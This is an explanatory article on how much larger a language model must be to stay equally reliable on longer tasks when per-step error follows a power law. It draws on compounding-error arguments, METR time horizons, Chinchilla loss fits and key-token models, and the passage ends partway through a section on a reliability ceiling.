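# How Large a Model Must Be to Stay Reliable on Longer Tasks When Error Falls as a Power Law

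## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, make mistakes, and longer tasks give them more chances to make one. Larger models tend to make fewer mistakes. Researchers have often found that the error rate follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of model size cuts it by the same percentage. If tasks become twice as long, how much larger must a model be to stay as reliable?

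### Parameters, tokens and steps

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the text so far as input and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers call such a model autoregressive because each new token depends on the ones before it. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of text. The number of parameters, written N, is a common measure of a model's size.

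Most tasks divide more naturally into steps than into tokens. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task with easily visible steps. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers, then supplied the words one at a time. For each word, the model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. Each lookup and addition together make one step, and the task length, T, is the number of steps that must all be correct. They tested models with 4 billion to about a trillion parameters.

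The per-step error, ε, is the probability that the model gets a step wrong, given that it got the earlier steps right. The condition matters because a model that has already made a mistake may do worse on later steps. Sinha and colleagues define "step accuracy" without this condition, counting an update as correct if it follows properly from the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake, because it must succeed 100 times in a row and 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. In general, if the model's chance of error on each step is ε, its chance of success on a task of T steps is (1 − ε)^T, provided that ε stays the same throughout and the model cannot repair a mistake.

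The same arithmetic gives the longest task that a model can complete with a chance of success of at least q. This length is the horizon at reliability q. With an error of 1% per step, the 50% horizon is 68 steps, since a 69th brings the chance of success just below one half. The 90% horizon for the same model is only 10 steps.

| Per-step error | Chance of completing 100 steps | 50% horizon | 90% horizon |
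|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 6 steps | 1 step |
| 1% | 37% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps | 21 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 692 steps | 105 steps |

### Power laws

A power law relates two quantities by a fixed exponent. For error ε and model size N, it takes the form ε = A·N^(−α), where A is a constant and α, the error exponent, sets how fast the error falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log ε = log A − α·log N, a straight line with slope −α. Researchers therefore plot such data on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 million to 10 million parameters is as wide as the step from 10 million to 100 million. If the points fall on a line, a power law fits them, and the steepness of the line gives the exponent.

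*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) gives a recent example from models that reason by generating one image frame after another. On a set of text tasks, the median error per frame fell from 0.174 in a model of 7.6 million parameters to 0.064 in one of 130 million, with a fitted exponent of 0.36. A model of 458 million parameters, left out of the fit, had a measured error 2% below the fit's prediction.

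The exponent α determines how much the error falls as a model grows. If α were 1, doubling the parameters would halve the error. At 0.36, doubling them removes about 22% of the error, and at 0.1 only about 7%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that with the exponent from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how models improve with scale, halving the error would take roughly 90 times as much training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training). Their figure is a ratio of compute, not of parameter counts, but a small exponent has the same effect in either case.

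A power law also never reaches zero. Each doubling of model size removes the same share of the remaining error, so the absolute gains shrink. On an ordinary chart, accuracy seems to flatten out just below 100%, although error still falls along a straight line on log-log axes.

### Two readings of compounding error

The formula (1 − ε)^T is at the centre of a well-known argument against autoregressive models. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, presented it in March 2023 at *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a public debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. That July, he put the reasoning on one slide of *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT (LeCun, 2023). The slide shows all possible sequences of tokens as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token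 has probability e of leading out of the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that at an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700. Miranda accepts the argument's algebra but disputes its assumptions: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. LeCun states the independence assumption openly in his slides for a later seminar, which PPC Land reported on.

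Multiplying the step probabilities together is valid even if errors tend to cluster, because ε is defined as the chance of error given no errors so far. The assumptions that ε is constant and that errors are never repaired are stronger. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* objected to the second, arguing that a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

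In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun acknowledged that techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers, may reduce e but leave the exponential decline in place. That is true, but it leaves open how small e can become and what each reduction requires.

Sinha and colleagues start from nearly the same assumptions and reach a hopeful conclusion. Solving the formula for length gives a horizon of about ln(q)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step and ln is the natural logarithm. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a test of single steps but doubles the length of task the model can complete. Raising it to 99.9% multiplies the length by ten. On this view, tests of short questions give a false impression that progress is slowing, because the gains show up only in long tasks.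 Sinha and colleagues use the constant-error formula only as an illustration, and in their own experiments they found that accuracy changes during a task.

A defender of LeCun's argument, quoted in the forum post, does the same calculation and finds the result discouraging, because halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat" and would only double the length of coherent text. Everyone in this exchange has the arithmetic right, but they disagree about how hard it is to halve the error. If error follows a power law in model size, the exponent determines how much larger the model must be to do that.

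How much the improvement is worth depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI coding tools. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be accurate within each interval. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer eventually sees little difference between a very large model and a modest one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable risk of failure, and keeps gaining from larger models because task length has no upper limit.

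### METR's time horizon

Unlike the steps of an artificial exercise, the steps of real work are hard to count. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

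To measure it, they collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related fields, from one-second choices to 30-hour projects. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. They then ran each AI agent, meaning a model together with software that lets it use tools, about eight times on every task. They fitted a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success on a task based on how long it takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. METR (2026) has since enlarged the collection to 228 tasks.

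A two-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours; agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. Nor does it mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The simple step formula does not capture this variation because it assigns the same chance of success to all tasks of equal length.

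The measure does not work for very high reliability. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If more were faulty, even a perfect model would appear to fall short of 99%.

Forecasters use the time horizon because ordinary benchmarks stop measuring progress once the best models score near the maximum, which may happen after only a year or two. Human working time has no maximum, and it puts weak and strong models on one scale, so researchers can draw a trend through many years of models. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calls human working time a common currency for very different tasks. Investors watch METR's chart as well as researchers, according to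 The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that many of METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human sample is small and biased. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that projections from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. These objections mainly concern what the horizon implies about real jobs and do not affect its definition.

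### Three ways to measure length

A task's length can thus be measured in tokens, steps or human working time, and an error rate means little without its unit. If a step takes 50 tokens and each token has a 0.1% chance of spoiling it, the step fails about 5% of the time. The same model may therefore look excellent when errors are counted per token but mediocre when they are counted per step.

Human time is the least precise of these units because it depends on who does the task. On a set of METR's own coding problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR also found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for its software tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task,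 because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

Ord proposed a way to relate steps to human time. If a longer task is a longer chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task, then an agent should have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. The model now looks too simple, because Ord has since concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance of failure per minute probably declines during a task.

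Task length can be measured in human working time, steps or tokens. For a question about doubling, the choice of unit matters less than whether the three grow in proportion. If a task that takes a person twice as long also has twice as many steps, and each step still needs the same number of tokens, then "twice as long" means the same thing in all three units. If longer tasks also have harder steps, "twice as long" no longer means the same thing in each unit, and ε rises with the length of the task.

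Suppose a model with N parameters completes tasks of length T with probability q, and its per-step error follows ε = A·N^(−α). If the task length doubles to 2T, by what factor must N grow to keep q the same?

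## How required model size follows from task length

To keep the same chance of success on a task with twice as many steps, a model must have about half the error rate per step. If per-step error falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, or about 7.7 times as many at α = 0.34.

### The derivation

A model with per-step error ε completes T steps with probability (1 − ε)^T. The longest task that it can complete with reliability q therefore satisfies

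(1 − ε)^T = q.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the power into a product:

T·ln(1 − ε) = ln q.

When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε. Since −ln q equals ln(1/q), this gives

T ≈ ln(1/q)/ε.

The horizon is thus inversely proportional to the error. At an error of 1%, the approximation gives a 50% horizon of 69.3 steps, while the exact equation gives 69.0. At an error of 10%, the approximate horizon is about 5% too long.

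Replacing ε with the power law A·N^(−α) brings in model size:

T ≈ ln(1/q)·N^α/A.

Solving for N gives the size that a task of length T requires:

N ≈ (A·T/ln(1/q))^(1/α).

For two tasks at the same reliability, A and ln(1/q) cancel in the ratio of model sizes, leaving N₂/N₁ = (T₂/T₁)^(1/α). Required model size therefore grows with task length as N ∝ T^(1/α), where 1/α is the size exponent.

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters makes an error on 1% of steps, so it completes 69 steps about half the time. To complete 138 steps half the time, it would need an error rate of 0.5%. If α is 0.34, that takes 7.7 billion parameters. The absolute sizes depend on A, which is about 11.5 in this example, but the factor of 7.7 for doubling the task length depends only on α.

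The derivation links error to task length through Proposition 1 of Sinha and colleagues, who define the horizon as the first step at which success drops below q. If p is the accuracy per step, the horizon is ln(q)/ln(p), rounded up. A model with 99% accuracy per step therefore has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, one more than the longest task it completes at least half the time. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models completed longer tasks, but they chose not to fit a law in model size because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

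Fogelson and colleagues combined this result with a power law for error. They concluded that the horizon grows as a power of training compute, and therefore exponentially over time if compute grows exponentially. The same algebra applies to parameters, but with a different exponent, because developers usually train larger models on more data as well. An exponent fitted to compute therefore cannot be used in the formula for N.

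There is also a route that starts from loss, the average surprise of a model predicting text. Fogelson and colleagues credit it to work that Schaeffer and colleagues published in 2023. The surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a loss of L corresponds to a probability of roughly e^(−L) for the correct token. If the loss falls as A·N^(−α), and if the tokens are independent, the chance of getting T tokens right is

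e^(−A·N^(−α)·T).

Setting this equal to q and solving for N gives the same formula as before, with loss in place of the error rate. Fogelson and colleagues apply the formula only to the part of the loss that a better model could remove.

This version also helps explain why a model's ability at long tasks can seem to appear suddenly. In the example above, each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the per-step error by 54%. On a task of 1,000 steps, however, the chance of success goes from 0.004% at 1 billion parameters to 1% at 10 billion, 12% at 100 billion and 38% at a trillion. Success follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Making the task ten times as long shifts the curve to the right by a factor of 870 in model size, without changing its shape.

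### What the derivation assumes

The formula for N assumes that steps are independent, that the error is the same at every step, that the model never recovers from a mistake, and that error follows a pure power law in model size. Independence matters least, since the definition of ε already allows for clustered errors, as long as ε stays constant.

Studies disagree about whether the error per step stays constant as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three possible shapes for the decline in success on longer tasks, using 10,664 runs by AI agents. The constant-error curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length and then failed. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), which used repetitive exercises with a single right answer, rejected constant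 error on all 19 of its curves because success fell faster than constant error would produce. Ord's revised view is instead that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. Longer tasks need larger models than the constant-error formula gives if the error per step rises with task length, and smaller ones if it falls.

If a model notices and repairs a fixed share r of its errors before they do harm, its effective error is (1 − r)·A·N^(−α), which has the same exponent. A model that repairs half its errors can complete tasks twice as long, but doubling the length again still requires 2^(1/α) times as many parameters. This factor shrinks only if larger models also repair a larger share of their errors, because the effective error then falls faster than ε does.

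For very long tasks, the most important assumption is that error follows a pure power law, which allows it to approach zero. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that error cannot approach zero on some tasks. The paper defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code have a ceiling of 100%, because the input determines what counts as correct. The ceiling is lower for an ambiguous coding request, which omits information the model needs, and for creative writing, where correctness depends partly on taste. Supplying the missing information, where it exists, can raise the ceiling, but adding parameters cannot.

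The ceiling is a share of information, not an error rate, but a similar limit on how low ε can fall would greatly increase the model size the formula requires. Suppose that any model, however large, gets 0.1% of steps wrong, so that ε = 0.001 + A·N^(−α). The 50% horizon then cannot exceed about 693 steps. For a model that starts with a total error of 1%, and with α = 0.34, the first doubling of the horizon multiplies the required parameters by 11, the second by 18 and the third by about 190. No model could achieve a fourth. Under a pure power law, each doubling would multiply the required parameters by 7.7.

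### How fast the required size grows

The next table applies N ∝ T^(1/α) to five illustrative values of α. Most are close to exponents that researchers have fitted to either loss or error rates, but none is the definitive exponent for language models. The highest is 0.36, which *Pixel is All You Need* reports for errors per image frame.

| Error exponent α | Size exponent 1/α | Growth in N for a task twice as long | Growth in N for a task ten times as long |
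|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 13.2 | 9,100 times | 14 trillion times |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| 0.34 | 2.9 | 7.7 times | 870 times |
| 0.36 | 2.8 | 6.9 times | 600 times |

With an exponent of 0.3 or more, a developer could plausibly double the task length by building a larger model, perhaps more than once. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the task length that a 1-billion-parameter model can handle would require a trillion parameters, roughly the size of the largest model that Sinha and colleagues tested. Increasing it tenfold would require 10 billion billion parameters, so a developer could not achieve that by building a larger model.

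The required growth in model size is also sensitive to small errors in α, especially when α is small. For a task ten times as long, raising α from 0.34 to 0.36 cuts the required growth by about a third. Raising it from 0.076 to 0.10, a similar absolute change, cuts the required growth by a factor of 1,400. A fitted exponent that is accurate enough to predict the next doubling may therefore be too imprecise to predict the model size needed for a task a hundred times as long.

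### The price of reliability

The required reliability, q, enters the formula only through ln(1/q), which falls from 0.69 at a reliability of 50% to 0.22 at 80% and 0.01 at 99%. The horizon shrinks in the same proportion. A model with an error of 1% per step can complete 69 steps about half the time, 22 steps with 80% reliability, and one step with 99% reliability.

A higher standard of reliability therefore has the same effect as a longer task. A model needs the same per-step error to complete a task 99% of the time as to complete one 69 times as long half the time, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. Raising reliability from 50% to 99% on a task of fixed length thus requires cutting the per-step error 69-fold, and the number of parameters this takes depends on the size exponent.

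| Required reliability | Horizon compared with the 50% horizon | Growth in N that restores the original length, at α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 times shorter | 28 times |
| 90% | 6.6 times shorter | 250 times |
| 99% | 69 times shorter | 260,000 times |
| 99.9% | 690 times shorter | 230 million times |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon by another factor of ten, so keeping the same task length requires roughly 870 times as many parameters. With a smaller exponent, even modest reliability requires many more parameters. At α = 0.10, going from 50% to 80% at the same task length would take about 84,000 times as many.

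Ord calculated how much more time, instead of how many more parameters, higher reliability requires. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

Under the formula, q affects the length of the horizon but not how fast it grows, so horizons at different reliabilities should double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. But this match is not strong evidence for a constant error, because any curve that keeps its shape while models improve would produce it.

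The gap between the two horizons fits less well. It should be 3.1-fold, but Kwa and colleagues measured gaps of four to six times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error of the predicted gap. A consistently wider gap could mean that the chance of failure falls during a task, or that the data mix easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant error rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a curve of success against task length cannot distinguish between these explanations.

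If horizons at every reliability grow as N^0.34, closing a gap of four to six times would take 59 to 190 times the parameters, instead of 28. The uncertainty is much greater at 99% reliability. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, then on the logistic curve that METR fits to its data, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. Restoring the original length would then take 6.5 million times the parameters, instead of 260,000. The data are not enough to show which figure is right, since Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure horizons even at 95%.

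### Diminishing returns and growing horizons

Accuracy per step can improve more and more slowly while the horizon grows exponentially. Sinha and colleagues show this by calculating the accuracy needed each time a model's 50% horizon doubles. The required accuracy is 50% for a horizon of one step, 70.7% for two, 84.1% for four, 91.7% for eight, 95.8% for 16 and 97.9% for 32. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points and the fifth only 2.

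This happens because the horizon depends on the error that remains, and a small gain in accuracy can remove a large part of it. Sinha and colleagues derive in their appendix that, near perfect accuracy, the horizon lengthens by about ln 2/(1 − p)² for each unit of improvement in the accuracy p. Going from 90% to 90.1% adds less than a tenth of a step to the 50% horizon, while going from 99% to 99.1% adds nearly eight steps.

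The calculation shows how much a gain in accuracy is worth, but not how many parameters it takes. Adding parameters brings diminishing returns, because the horizon grows as N^α and α is less than 1. In the example with α = 0.34, models with 1 billion, 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion parameters have 50% horizons of about 69, 150, 330 and 730 steps. The horizon more than doubles each time, but each added parameter contributes less. The first 9 billion extra parameters add about nine steps per billion, the next 90 billion add about two, and the last 900 billion add less than half a step. At α = 0.10, a model with ten times the parameters would have a horizon only 26% longer.

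As LeCun argues, a fixed model's chance of success shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. But if the model can grow with the task, the formula implies that the size it needs rises only as a power of task length, which is far slower than exponential growth once tasks are long enough. How manageable that growth is depends on the power. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that computer scientists often treat problems as tractable when the resources they need grow as a power of the problem's size, but that the powers they meet in practice are rarely above 3. At α = 0.34, the size exponent is just under 3. Using exponents from a 2020 OpenAI study, Forethought calculates that the number of parameters must grow as the 13th power of accuracy, which it defines as the reciprocal of loss. It regards growth that steep as a sign of very inefficient scaling, and says AI has still improved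 quickly because developers have been able to increase their spending so fast.

Whether a larger model is worth the expense depends partly on the value of long tasks. The forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* argues that small gains in one-step accuracy compound over many steps, so they can justify a steep rise in cost. Sinha and colleagues similarly observe that employers often pay people for their time, so an agent's value may depend on how long a task it can complete. But if value rises only in proportion to task length, doubling the horizon doubles the value, while at α = 0.34 it multiplies the parameter count by 7.7. Even then, larger models can be a good investment if their value starts far above their cost, but each doubling narrows the margin. For the advantage to last, the value of a task would have to grow faster than roughly the cube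 of its length, or the cost per parameter would have to keep falling.

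## When prediction loss can stand for an error rate

Like most published exponents, the 0.34 in these examples comes from a law for loss, but the formula for model size requires an error rate. Loss and error are nearly the same when only one token is correct at each point in a text. In ordinary writing, several tokens would often be acceptable, so a model can have a substantial loss without making any mistakes.

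### Where loss and error agree

Suppose that only one token can correctly continue a text. A loss of ℓ on that token, in units called nats, means that the model gave it a probability of e^(−ℓ). If the software samples, picking each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, the chance of an error is

ε = 1 − e^(−ℓ) ≈ ℓ.

The prediction loss is close to the error rate when the loss is small. A loss of 0.01 nats means an error rate of just under 1%. A loss of 0.25 means 22%, and a loss of 1 means 63%.

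The chance that a model produces one particular text of T tokens is exactly e^(−LT), where L is the average loss per token on that text. Fogelson and colleagues derive this by assuming that the tokens are independent, but the assumption is unnecessary for a single text because the model computes each token's probability from all the tokens before it.

Loss averaged over many tasks is a less reliable guide to the error rate. Suppose half of all tasks have a total loss of 0.1 nats and the other half 5 nats. A model completes 90% of the easy tasks and under 1% of the hard ones, or 46% overall. A success rate calculated from the average total loss, 2.55 nats, would be only 8%. Average loss understates a model's success rate when tasks vary widely in difficulty, as METR's do.

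A few very bad predictions have a similar effect. If a model gives the right token a probability of one in a million, that token adds 13.8 nats to the total loss but can cause only one error. When the model samples its output and each point has only one right token, the average error can therefore be far below the average loss, but never above it. An exponent for average loss also applies to error only if these rare, large losses make up a steady share of the total as models grow.

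### Where they diverge

A model can have reducible loss without making any errors. If writers choose "big" half the time and "large" the other half, no model can predict which word comes next, and the loss floor at that point is 0.69 nats. A model that gives "big" a probability of 90% and "large" 10% has a further 0.51 nats of reducible loss, but its error rate is zero because both words are right. Majumdar writes average loss as the unpredictability of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This divergence is the reducible loss.

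A model can also have no reducible loss and still make errors. If one in ten people who write down a certain fact get it wrong, a model that matches their writing perfectly has no reducible loss, but its samples will still get the fact wrong 10% of the time.

Software can avoid that mistake by always choosing the most likely token instead of sampling, which changes the relation between loss and error. If the right token has a probability of 60%, sampling fails 40% of the time and choosing the most likely token never fails, but if the right token has 40% and a wrong one has 60%, choosing the most likely token always fails. This method can pick a wrong token only if the right token's probability is at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69 nats. Its error rate therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.69.

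The average loss sets an upper limit on the error rate but no matching lower limit. At a loss of 0.01 nats, the error rate can be as high as 1.4%, but it is zero if every right token has a probability of 99%. As a model grows, its error can drop suddenly when the right token becomes more likely than a wrong one, while its loss falls smoothly, so the two need not have the same exponent.

Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, and warns that this is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Even text on the right subject may differ from the task, because researchers usually compute loss on finished text written by people, whereas a model doing a task has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

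### The three-token check

The Chinchilla study, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, allows a simple test of what happens if reducible loss is read as error. They fitted the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 is the loss floor. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the parameter term is 0.083 nats and the data term is 0.163, so the reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token. If all of the reducible loss counted as a chance of failure, the 50% horizon would be ln 2/0.25, or about three tokens.

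Average reducible loss on web text is not the error rate on a task. Language models write thousands of usable tokens, but if this loss were the error rate, a 50% horizon of 2,000 tokens would require a loss of 0.00035 nats, about 700 times smaller than Chinchilla's. More parameters alone could not achieve this, because the data term would remain, and even an infinitely large model with the same training data would have a horizon of only four tokens.

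This result rules out using prediction loss for the size of the error, but not necessarily for its exponent. If a fixed 1/700 of the reducible loss led to task failures, only the constant A would change, as it does when a model repairs a fixed share of its errors. Whether the loss exponent can be used therefore depends on whether that share stays fixed as models grow.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

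The share changes when developers change how they train models. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

Over the same period, METR's time horizon grew about 90-fold, from four minutes for GPT-4 to six hours for GPT-5.2, calculated from figures in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. If loss could stand for error, GPT-5.2 would have had about a ninetieth of GPT-4's reducible loss. But the later model's loss of 0.76 shows that GPT-4 had at least 0.15 nats left to remove, and GPT-5.2 had removed little of it.

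Much of the improvement came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, developers reward the model for good answers and actions. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. OpenAI says that reasoning in writing before answering greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering this loss.

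IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the figures for several OpenAI models. Kaplan compared the models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats per token) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
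| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

These losses are not perfectly comparable. According to thezvi, OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens each contain more text to predict, so the loss per token tends to rise even if the model predicts the text equally well. But Anthropic's models show the same pattern. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

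Loss is more informative about models that differ mainly in their pretraining. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining. Lower loss may also have contributed to recent progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The mathematical results came during the faster decline, but thezvi cautions that lower loss may not have caused them, since many other things were improving too.

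Even when losses are comparable, converting them to horizons requires knowing the floor, or irreducible loss, which OpenAI does not know for its code. If the floor were zero, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 16% of the reducible loss and lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.2. If it were 0.6, the same change would remove about half of the reducible loss and nearly double the horizon. The choice of floor also affects the exponents that researchers fit.

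### Errors at a few key tokens

A model might write long texts despite a sizeable loss because most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that serious errors are concentrated at "key tokens", which depend on distant context or general knowledge. Factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic are examples. Grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. If a text of n tokens has k key tokens, their formula for the chance that it is correct is

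P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key is the error rate at key tokens and e_non the much lower rate elsewhere.

Their main evidence is a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, which compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one. The long context made a large difference for about 9% of tokens. Models' loss on those tokens closely tracked their performance on long-context tasks, while loss on the other 91% had almost no relation to it. This supports the idea that much of average loss is irrelevant to success.

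How much this helps with longer tasks depends on how the number of key tokens grows. Suppose that errors elsewhere are negligible and that the error at key tokens follows A·N^(−α). If a fixed share c of tokens are key, a task of T tokens has cT of them, and

N ≈ (cA·T/ln(1/q))^(1/α).

The share of key tokens, c, changes the constant but leaves the exponent at 1/α. If c is 9%, the horizon is 11 times longer than if every token were key. In the Chinchilla example, if key tokens had the average reducible loss, the horizon would grow from about three tokens to 31, which is still far too short.

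If the number of key tokens instead grows as cT^γ, with γ below 1, setting the chance of success equal to q gives

exp(−c·T^γ·A·N^(−α)) = q,

and therefore

N ≈ (cA·T^γ/ln(1/q))^(1/α) ∝ T^(γ/α).

With γ = 0.5, the size exponent is half as large. Arbuzov and colleagues consider this case, in which the number of key tokens grows as the square root of length, and also cases in which it grows logarithmically or stops rising. The table shows the required increase in model size for each case at α = 0.34. For logarithmic growth, the increase depends on the starting length, which is 1,000 tokens here.

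| Number of key tokens | Growth in N for a task twice as long | Growth in N for a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of all tokens | 7.7 times | 870 times |
| Grows as the square root of length | 2.8 times | 30 times |
| Grows as the logarithm of length | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Stops growing | No growth | No growth |

The rows differ enormously, and the evidence does not establish which is right. A stable share of 9% would put language models in the top row. Arbuzov and colleagues present slower growth as a hypothesis, reasoning that even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. They also cite a method that compresses 99% of a model's context while losing less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. That result shows how little of the context a model may need to keep, but it doesn't measure how many decisions the model must get right.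 They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on one benchmark.

The lower rows also require the error rate at ordinary tokens, e_non, to become very low as the text gets longer. Even a constant e_non of 0.001% would by itself limit the 50% horizon to about 69,000 tokens. If e_non fell with model size but not with position in the text, ordinary tokens would eventually cause most failures, because their number grows in proportion to T. If e_non fell with the same α, the size exponent would then return to 1/α.

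Counting steps instead of tokens avoids part of the problem, because a step can include many tokens whose exact choice doesn't matter. In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, the number of critical decisions grows in proportion to length, so γ is 1. A longer report might instead elaborate on the same few decisions, which would make γ lower, so γ probably depends on the kind of work.

### What the reliability ceiling proves

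No model can avoid errors that arise because the input lacks the necessary information. For an input X and a right output Y, Majumdar's reliability ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before seeing the input, and I(X;Y) is how much the input reduces it. By the theorem, a model of any architecture or size cannot produce an output that contains more information about Y than the input does. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message cannot add information about its source.

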